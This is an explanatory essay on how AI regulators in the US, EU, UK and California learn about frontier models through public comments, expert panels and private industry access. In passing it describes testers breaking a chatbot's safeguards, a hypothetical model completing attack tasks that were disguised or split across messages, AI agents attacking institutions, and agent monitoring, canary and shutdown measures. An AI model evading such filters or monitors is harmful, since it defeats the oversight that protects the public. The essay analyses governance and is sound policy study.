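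CAISI made some decisions before its call for comments closed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a programme that CAISI announced in February, with agent identity among its research priorities. Many commenters also recommended work on agent identity, but the call was still open when CAISI announced that it would do this work.

### Ten thousand comments on one plan

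The White House received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. Consultations that get this much attention often attract form letters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such letters side by side. They are almost identical, except that one sender is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small business with clients in the entertainment industry. Both letters complain that OpenAI and Google have recently demanded exceptions to copyright law, which suggests that they were sent to the Action Plan consultation, where both companies had raised copyright.

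Officials learn from letters like these that many people object to something, and why, but the letters contain no technical safety information. Tran and colleagues cite *Lost in the Flood?*, a 2022 study by Steven Balla and colleagues, as evidence that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how much an agency has learned. CAISI probably learned more about AI agents from the few dozen companies and research groups that answered its technical questions than it could have from thousands of form letters.

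### What commenters cite

To measure the evidence in public comments on AI, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and found 208 notices that mentioned AI or related terms. They kept 40 dockets, the files agencies open for each consultation, from ten agencies. Each docket had to concern AI and to have led to a government response such as a report or guidance, so their data cannot show how often agencies ask for views and then do nothing.

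The dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, extra attachments and copies of form letters. That left 2,664 comments, or about one in five.

Four people first marked the citations in six comments and compared their work. The team then marked up another 101 comments as an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extracted citations from the whole collection, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. It found 82% of the links in the answer key, and 80% of the links it returned were correct. Its accuracy on footnotes and reference lists was about the same.

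The team sorted the sources into websites, research articles, government documents and legal texts. Simple rules, such as looking for web addresses that end in .gov, classified most of them. For 2,714 that remained, the team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and kept only the half of its answers that it rated high-confidence. They checked 623 of those by hand and found three mistakes. The final count was 26,540 sources, of which 54% were websites and 20% were research articles.

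Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues compared the groups at equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Government, university, civil society and trade commenters cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. The table gives the number of sources for each group and shows how often each group cited its own research.

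| Commenter | Sources in a comment of typical length | Research citations to the group's own work | Own-research citations that were to preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | – | – |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 117 of 748 (16%) | 75 of 117 (64%) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 7 of 443 (2%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 27 of 173 (16%) | 5 of 27 (19%) |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 179 of 1,302 (14%) | 87 of 179 (49%) |
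| Universities | 9.6 | 462 of 1,146 (40%) | 178 of 462 (39%) |

Universities cited research at about eight times the rate of businesses. The paper gives this ratio as 7.84 in the text and 8.16 in a chart. The text matches the statistical model, whose coefficients of 0.348 for universities and a further 1.711 for research articles add up to 2.059, and *e* raised to that power is 7.84. The chart also differs slightly from the text on other groups, so it may come from a different run of the model. The model's table lists 26 dockets instead of 40, perhaps because the filters removed every comment from the other 14. These discrepancies don't change the broad result, but the chart's margin of error, from 4.56 to 14.60, is too wide to justify reporting either figure to two decimal places.

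Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, but did not cite research significantly more often. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies arguing from experience and their associations making the legal case. An official who read only the companies' comments would therefore underestimate how well industry had prepared its argument.

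About half of business comments cited the company's own material, including its websites and research. Other groups also cited their own material. Just 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

Businesses differed more in the kind of their own research they cited. As the table shows, 64% of it was preprints, which are papers posted before a journal or conference has reviewed them. That figure rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues call that part of their analysis exploratory. Preprints are also normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all the research citations, and the groups did not differ significantly once the analysis allowed for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research,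 but in the paper's figures universities do so much more often.

### Citations and new information

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for Wagner's theory of information capture. If the theory held here, business comments would contain more technical evidence than other comments, but they contain less.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow, because a count of citations leaves out a company's unpublished test results. Suppose Larkfield and a university laboratory each send CAISI a comment of the same length. The laboratory cites ten published papers. Larkfield cites four sources and also reports that its model refused 194 of the 200 tasks in its Harbour test. Counting citations would credit the laboratory with more than twice as much evidence, even though CAISI's staff could have found the ten papers themselves and could have learned about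 the 194 refusals only from Larkfield.

Comparing comments at equal length also hides their volume, which information capture depends on. A company that files 6,000 pages with few references per page would look restrained by this measure, even if nobody else had time to read them. Tran and colleagues left out second and later attachments, which were mostly duplicates or supporting material such as research papers. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so the effect on the averages is probably small, but a company that wanted to overwhelm an agency with material might well do it in attachments.

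The business category is also broad, grouping frontier AI developers with every other company that commented. Most of those other companies know no more about the dangers of an unreleased model than a university does. Studying the few developers separately might give a different result.

Tran and colleagues also sort commenters by role. They take two of the roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke: the issue advocate, who narrows an official's options, and the honest broker, who widens them. They see civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source. This reading is generous, because a campaign group can cite laws, studies and newspapers that all favour the same policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not record which policies a comment supports.

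The study establishes that businesses present less published evidence in these consultations than most other organisations. Tran and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. A CAISI official who wants published research would do better to turn to universities and civil society groups, but still needs the developer for facts about a particular model.

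Developers mostly use public comments to share results they would gladly share anyway, such as Larkfield's 194 refusals, and leave out results like the 70 break-ins. Outsiders can occasionally point to problems nobody has looked for by suggesting experiments the developer never thought of, but they usually cannot run those experiments on an unreleased model.

### What agencies do with comments

Research on binding rules shows more about influence, because scholars can compare the draft with the final version, but the results conflict. Two early studies, from 1998 and 2002, found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, reached a different conclusion. Tran and colleagues summarise that paper and related work as showing that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and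 that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. More recent studies, which use computers to analyse large numbers of comments, find at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain.

An agency can discuss a comment at length and still reject it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

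This does not refute Yackee and Yackee. Agencies could cite and reject more comments from businesses than from anyone else and still make most of their changes at the request of businesses. And when an agency cites a comment without changing the rule, the commenter has not necessarily lost, since some commenters support the draft as it is.

In a 2024 survey by Rachel Topazian and colleagues, 115 former regulators from the Environmental Protection Agency said that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. These are self-reports, and the former officials may overstate how much data influenced them. If their accounts are accurate, an AI developer that submits original test results has an advantage over a critic who cites existing research, and the developer chooses which results to include.

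Most of this research concerns binding rules, so how far it applies to a call like CAISI's is uncertain. CAISI had no draft to defend and no reason to fear a lawsuit, so it could ignore a strong argument from a small company as easily as a weak one from a powerful company. A summary organised around what commenters widely agreed on can also hide the single comment that identifies a new danger. CAISI's staff may have noticed such comments anyway, and CAISI could follow them up with its own work. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, CAISI had already tested how attackers can hijack agents and had concluded that evaluations need to anticipate weaknesses that are not yet known.

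### New York's rules on frontier AI

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, requires the largest developers to adopt safety protocols and report incidents. It also creates an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo written in response, describes what a law of this kind will miss. Matias and Zhang are not developers and have no confidential test results to offer.

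The Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because the danger also depends on how much the agent can do alone, which tools it has and where people use it. They also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model may never learn about an incident, so the incident could go unreported if only developers have to report. They want the duty to report to apply to everyone involved in putting a model to use.

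They also warn that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents, and suggest that the state make reports less burdensome to file. They ask for common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, and for strong rules on conflicts of interest. DIGIT could use this advice to design better questions, but the memo contains no information about what has happened inside any particular company.

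In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. New York could learn about this danger, which developers might not have looked for, from a public comment. A reporting duty limited to the developers of the largest models might never have revealed it.

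## Expert advisory panels

Officials choose the outside experts who sit on an advisory panel and can ask them follow-up questions, whereas anyone can answer a public call for comment. In American law, these panels are called advisory committees. Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, counts about 1,000 of them across the federal government, with some 70,000 members. The system cost $395 million in 2011, or about $5,600 per member. The cost per member is low because members keep their usual jobs and receive only expenses and a small daily payment.

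The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used panels for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first give the FDA its trial results, which the agency's reviewers analyse. If the FDA wants outside advice, it sends the company's analysis and its own to a committee made up mostly of doctors and statisticians, and publishes versions without the trade secrets. At the meeting, which is usually public, the company and the FDA's reviewers each present their case. Members question both and vote on questions the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then makes its own decision.

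FDA panels are well informed partly because the law requires companies to give the agency their data before the panel meets. Suppose a panel of AI experts reviewed Larkfield's new model. If the panel could read only what Larkfield had published, it would learn about the 194 refusals but not the 70 break-ins, which would appear in a file like the FDA's. Neither source would include a test of dozens of copies working together for days, but a good panel member might ask why nobody had tried one, and the agency could pass the question on to Larkfield.

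### The rules for panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels that advise US agencies or the President. Each panel needs a written charter, which normally lapses after two years unless renewed. Its membership must be fairly balanced in points of view, and neither special interests nor the official who appointed the panel may improperly influence its advice. The agency must announce meetings in advance and generally must open the meetings and the panel's papers to the public. It can close a meeting when the panel will discuss classified information or trade secrets.

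Members who serve for their own expertise usually count as temporary government employees, so conflict-of-interest law bars them from matters in which they have a financial stake unless the agency decides its need for them justifies a waiver. Members who openly represent an industry or a campaign group do not face the same bar, because their allegiance is already known.

An agency does not have to follow a panel's advice. By law, the President must tell Congress within a year what he will do about a presidential panel's public report, or why he will do nothing. In January 2025, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 2020, held a public meeting and approved ten recommendations to the new administration. According to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*, one was to authorise the AI Safety Institute,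 as the US testing centre was then called, and increase its funding. A year and a half later, the bill to establish the centre in law had only just passed a House committee.

The EU's AI Act created a Scientific Panel with a more formal role. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts to it for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models, including how to evaluate them and which ones pose risks serious enough for the Act's strictest rules. The Act requires the experts to be independent of AI companies and to declare their interests publicly. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* adds that they serve in a personal capacity and that no country may have more than three citizens on the panel. Companies have seats on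 a separate Advisory Forum.

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strictest rules. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to do either. Separately, the panel can ask the Commission to send a developer a formal information request if the experts need the answer for their work.

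The panel can therefore obtain unpublished information if it persuades the Commission to ask for it. It must also justify its request, which is difficult when the danger lies in an internal model unknown outside the company. It is unclear whether the panel had issued an alert by December 2026. Alerts go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders might not know about one.

### How often the FDA follows its panels

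Two studies compared the votes of FDA panels with the agency's decisions. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, found that the FDA went against about 22% of panel recommendations from 2008 to 2015, and that it was stricter than the panel in about three quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 409 meetings on drugs between 2010 and 2021. They found that the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that panels supported but withheld approval from only 67% of those that panels opposed.

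In both studies, the FDA usually followed its panel's recommendation, but it looks stricter than its advisers in the first study and more lenient in the second. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the FDA can turn down a drug at first and approve it later, after the company has supplied more data.

Agreement between the FDA and its advisory panels is weaker evidence of the panels' influence than it seems. The FDA's reviewers and the panel study the same trials, so they would often reach the same conclusion even if they never spoke to each other. The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a panel and writes the questions. To measure a panel's influence directly, a researcher would need to know what the FDA had intended to do before the meeting.

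Regulators can face a backlash when they ignore a panel that meets in public. In November 2020, an FDA committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug whose two main trials had given conflicting results. On the central question of whether the successful trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The committee could not block approval, and the FDA approved the drug the following June. Three committee members resigned, and Congress investigated.

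### What financial ties do to votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *JAMA*, examined 221 FDA drug panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict of interest, and people with conflicts seldom recused themselves. When the researchers recounted the votes without those participants, the margin became less favourable to the drug in most cases, but the majority position never changed.

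Pham-Kanter (2014), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, compared the votes of nearly 1,400 panel members between 1997 and 2011 by type of financial tie. Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and no other company's. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

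Money may not explain all of these differences. A company is likely to invite people who already think well of its products onto its advisory board, and they might have voted the same way without the invitation. The cause matters less than the pattern to an official choosing a panel, because those members are more likely to favour the company either way.

A rough calculation suggests that such members could change the result of a close vote. Suppose 11 people vote independently, and each has a 52% chance of siding with the company. The company wins a majority about 55% of the time. If two of the 11 sit on its advisory board and each sides with it 84% of the time, it wins about 71% of the time. Real panel members hear the same evidence and often agree with one another, so fewer votes are this close. That may be why Lurie and colleagues found no majority that depended on members with conflicts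 of interest. Questions about the safety of an AI model might divide experts more evenly, because there is no equivalent of a large clinical trial to settle them.

### Why officials create panels

Doherty tests two explanations for why agency heads set up expert panels. The information hypothesis is that their staff lack knowledge that would be slow or expensive to acquire. The political control hypothesis is that agency heads do not trust their staff. A new agency head whose politics differ from those of the permanent staff cannot easily tell whether the staff's advice reflects the evidence or their own preferences, and outside experts can check it.

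A panel can add to an agency's knowledge at two points. Before the staff have formed a view, it can answer their questions and save them weeks of reading. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses a panel this way when it considers paying for a new treatment. After the staff have done their work, a panel can review it in public, as FDA panels do, which gives the staff a reason to be thorough. Doherty argues that a panel has an advantage over private consultants here, because experts who advise in public risk their reputations if their advice turns out badly. However, staff may do less work if they expect the panel to do it for them.

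Her data cover every federal advisory committee created, renewed or closed between 2001 and 2011. She kept the technical panels that agency heads had set up by choice, and left out small agencies and those dealing with defence and foreign policy. She measured how technical an agency's work was by the share of its employees in professional or technical jobs. The table gives her model's predictions for an otherwise average agency between 2001 and 2008. The last column converts them into the typical wait for a new panel.

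| Employees in professional or technical jobs | Expected new technical panels per year | Roughly one new panel every |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 26 years |
| 39% (the average) | 0.10 | 10 years |
| 58% | 0.27 | 4 years |
| 78% (the highest) | 0.85 | 14 months |

The prediction for the most technical agencies is imprecise, ranging from 0.11 to 1.58 panels per year, but the trend is clear. Political disagreement between agency heads and their staff did not by itself predict new panels on any of Doherty's three measures. Agency heads also did not create more panels in the first year of a presidency, when they would have had the most reason to distrust the staff they inherited. But technical work had a somewhat larger effect in agencies whose employees were less satisfied with their leaders, which Doherty calls tentative support for the control hypothesis.

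Doherty concludes that agency heads create panels mainly for expertise. One weakness is that she measures how many experts an agency already has, but her hypothesis is about a shortage of them. An agency with many scientists might create more panels because it makes more scientific decisions. Her data also exclude state panels and panels created by presidents or legislators, so they provide little evidence about the motives behind the most prominent AI panels in the United States.

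Balla and Wright (2001) argue in *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* that legislators require agencies to consult panels so that interest groups can supply information and warn Congress if an agency strays from what it wanted. Their evidence comes from appointments to a national council on drinking water, where support from interest groups helped candidates win seats. If they are right, whoever chooses a panel's members can shape what the agency hears. A panel on AI with several seats for developers and one for a consumer group might give honest advice but still raise mostly the developers' concerns.

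### California's two panels

In September 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on AI developers, and appointed his first expert group on frontier AI to recommend a better approach. Its members were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

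The report neither supports nor opposes any bill. Its principles include more public information about models, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It describes its evidence as published research, historical cases and simulations. The historical cases include the consumer products and energy industries, where companies had withheld damaging evidence. Developers could comment on the draft like anyone else, but the report's account of its methods does not suggest that they provided unpublished test results.

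The report affected SB 53. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in early 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing service. After the report came out, he added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed the bill in September. The final law did not include compulsory outside evaluation.

SB 1047 had already included the report's ideas about safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the report's main contribution was probably political. Newsom had vetoed that bill, but it was easier for him to sign a later one that followed the advice of experts he had chosen. A panel can therefore change a law without giving the government new information about a particular model.

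Newsom appointed a second panel in September 2026, after AI agents attacked the computer systems of governments, banks and other companies. According to Random Lengths News, its four members are Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies AI and the law; Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who later worked at the White House. Newsom asked them how to update the state's AI safety laws and how to ensure that someone could shut down a dangerous model.

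The governor published the panel's recommendations on 18 November. They would give the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design new AI. Independent auditors licensed by the state would test models throughout training and use, which the 2025 law had not required. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wanted faster and wider incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the legislature had not yet acted.

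It is unclear whether any developer showed this panel confidential material. The incidents that prompted its work were already in the news. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which suggests that the state did not already have those figures. The panel's four members had about two months and no legal power to demand documents, so they could hardly have inspected several companies' internal systems, but they could identify what information the state lacked and propose a law to obtain it.

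### The President's science advisers

The federal government gave a similar task to a panel with much closer ties to industry. At its first meeting in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force decided to commission the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risks. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", among other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

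President Trump had named the council's first 13 members in March. Only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a university researcher, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. The others included Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops frontier models; Google's co-founder Sergey Brin; and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most developers. AIP, an American physics organisation, considers the membership strikingly different from that of earlier presidents' councils. It also notes that the council can have up to 24 members and that the White House promised more appointments, so the balance may have changed since.

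Earlier councils also had members from industry. According to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*, President Biden's council discussed a report on AI in scientific research for nearly an hour in public in 2024 before approving it unanimously. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was one of the presenters, but he sat alongside academics. That report was also about how scientists should use AI, whereas the new one concerns dangers for which some members' own companies may be responsible.

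The council's co-chair David Sacks, a venture capitalist, also takes part in the task force that commissioned the report, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He is therefore among both those requesting the advice and those giving it. The task force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to produce its own report on AI's risks and opportunities, although it can extend its work.

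The council's report had probably not appeared by early December. According to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the White House told reporters in November that Trump had commissioned it. On 3 December, task force members met six companies to discuss outside auditors and internal controls. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the report. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell what evidence the council has used.

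Some council members can find out things about unreleased models that no academic could, but they may not share them with the government. Zuckerberg could choose whether to tell the council about a dangerous result at Meta, and if he did, Brin would hear it too. Another developer would hesitate to send its confidential results to a council that includes two of its rivals. Government officials could collect the results separately and give the council a summary without company names. The task force has said that it will consult developers, but it has not said whether it will pass on what they say.

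### When the best-informed experts work for developers

Supporters of including industry members argue that a panel without them would be independent but badly informed. The people who trained a frontier model know the most about it, and many of the outsiders who understand such models have worked for developers or depend on them for access. The EU's independent panel, for example, includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for developers.

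Experts also move from advisory panels to developers. Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, was an Anthropic executive by November 2026, when he welcomed the second California panel's recommendations. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced the 2025 report. But a rule that covers only members' current employers and investments would miss any influence from jobs they hope to get later.

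A panel can hear from developers without giving them a vote. FDA panels question the company's scientists at length, and the technical panels in Doherty's study admitted interest-group representatives only as non-voting members. An AI panel could likewise question Larkfield's engineers for a day, then vote without them in the room. The engineers could still leave out the 70 break-ins, so the panel would also need the test records.

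Pham-Kanter's results suggest that regulators could also prefer experts with ties to several competing companies over those with ties to only one. This might work when a panel is judging Larkfield's model, because Larkfield's rivals gain if the model is delayed. It would work less well when the panel is advising on rules for every developer, because the developers an expert consults for might all prefer looser rules, even if the expert has no favourite among them.

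Governments can also reduce outside experts' dependence on developers. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The second California panel recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Auditors could then criticise a company without losing their next contract, and they would gain experience that now comes mostly from working for a developer or with its permission.

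The objection is strongest for panels that see only public information, because they can learn more only from their members' private knowledge. The FDA depends less on insiders because companies must submit their trials, and agency staff analyse them before the panel meets. An AI panel would need both the records and staff to prepare them. Sixty experts with other jobs could not read months of an AI agent's activity logs, but they could tell the AI Office which logs to demand and judge whether its staff had understood them.

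## Industry and interest-group access to regulators

A company can ask a regulator for a meeting. Its engineers can also join a working group with the regulator's staff, or a consortium, a standing body whose members agree to do technical work with an agency. Officials may invite the company to workshops on draft rules, and it can send them policy papers at any time. Universities, trade associations and campaign groups use the same routes. People who did not take part usually cannot see what the others said, or they find out too late to respond.

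### What companies give and what they get

Companies offer officials data, engineers' time and suggested wording. For example, Microsoft agreed to work with CAISI on shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for testing models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Companies can also explain what went wrong and report on fixes, which they could hardly do in a public docket. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said developers try to fix such problems and then report back.

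Suppose AISI wants to know why Larkfield's model completed 70 of the 200 Harbour tasks when the requests looked like routine maintenance. A written filing might give the number without the cause. In a meeting, an engineer could explain that Larkfield's filter reads each message separately and so misses a harmful task split across several. AISI could then check whether other developers' filters have the same weakness.

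In return, Larkfield learns early what officials are planning and can influence their definitions. Suppose a draft rule requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 10% of a standard set of cyberattack tasks. Larkfield suggests testing models "as released, using ordinary requests". Under those conditions, its model completed at most 3% of the Harbour tasks, compared with 35% when the requests were disguised. Larkfield's wording would exempt the model from the rule, and an official who did not know that disguising requests made such a difference might find the wording sensible.

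A campaign group that knew a company was misleading the regulator would object, but it isn't at their private meeting. Private access therefore excludes opponents whose presence could make a biased company's claims more reliable.

Policy papers reach more people but usually contain less about any one company. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a paper by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes "emerging industry practices" for testing dangerous capabilities. An official can learn from it how developers tend to test their models, but not whether Larkfield tests its models that way. Such papers can still shape policy, because officials who need a standard quickly may start from what companies already do.

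### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it leaves the details to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

In the summer of 2024, the European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build products on their models, other industry bodies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to help draw up the Code. About 1,000 participants joined. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risks. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks.

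The model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first for 23 October, three weeks before the first full draft came out. The Commission's stated reason was that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. The AI Office said it would share minutes of the workshops with the other participants.

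A workshop is worth much more than a written comment when so many people are commenting. If each of the 1,000 participants had sent five pages on a draft, the 13 chairs would have had 5,000 pages to read, or about 385 each. In a workshop, a company could explain its objection to the people writing the text and answer their doubts on the spot.

The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they called the feedback "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes". They repeated this in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and asked for more comments through a survey, the working groups and the provider workshops.

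The most disputed change to the safety text was to the list of risks developers had to assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks that developers might consider, and automated AI research no longer had its own entry.

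Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission that month to express "grave concern". They argued that the drafts weakened the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks but also told developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on those rights, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Most of the leading developers signed the Code, but Meta refused.

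### Did the companies weaken it?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting of the EU AI Code while it was under way, relying on interviews and companies' lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), the groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the groups named.

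One of their documents was a confidential Meta paper on the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes Meta as calling that draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Near the end of the process, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, added that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. In June 2025, the two campaign groups took a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, saying that the Commission had failed to respond to it, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

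The Commission had defended the separate workshops from the beginning, arguing that the companies would have to follow the Code. It also described the process as inclusive and transparent, and noted that independent experts led it. The chairs published a reply saying they had drawn on feedback from every channel. After the Code came out, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate.

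The companies clearly had extra access, since the Commission announced the workshops, but it is harder to show that this access changed the text. Companies had argued for a narrower list of risks, but a scientist might have argued for the same thing if they thought discrimination was as likely with a small model as with a large one. The chairs said feedback had led to substantial changes, but they did not say whose feedback had led to which change. The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, but that letter became public in April, after the third draft had already narrowed the list.

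LobbyControl has since compared companies' positions with a different set of EU proposals, in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*. This method can show that officials proposed what a company wanted, but not whether they would have done so without its influence.

### Best practice without a mandate

In the UK, AISI is developing technical practices with AI developers but cannot require developers to follow them. On 12 October 2026, it published a plan setting out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them.

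AISI's position with the companies was already delicate. In September, Anthropic did not let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI's director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On the day AISI published its plan, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

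An institute in that position has reason to avoid proposing practices that developers would find burdensome. But AISI probably learns things from daily contact that the chairs of the EU Code could not have learned from a few workshops, and developers may speak more openly when nothing they say can immediately become a rule. AISI is also less dependent on any one company's account because it deals with several developers and belongs to an international network of similar institutes. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026.

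In the United States, NIST set up a consortium in 2024 with more than 200 members, including the leading developers, universities and civil society groups. It is now called the NIST SI Consortium and does much of its work in task groups. Task Group 8, which covers what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, commented on October's ten voluntary incident practices.

The practices show why an agency would want developers' help. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to let agents connect only to approved addresses, and to plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. They also advise checking that monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting an agent after an incident. People who have run such agents know which of these measures tend to fail and which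 would be expensive for their employers.

It is unclear which members of Task Group 8 commented, or what they asked the agencies to change. A company that wanted a narrow definition of an incident could have argued for it in the task group without outsiders knowing, whereas it would have had to argue openly in a reply to CAISI's public call on agent security.

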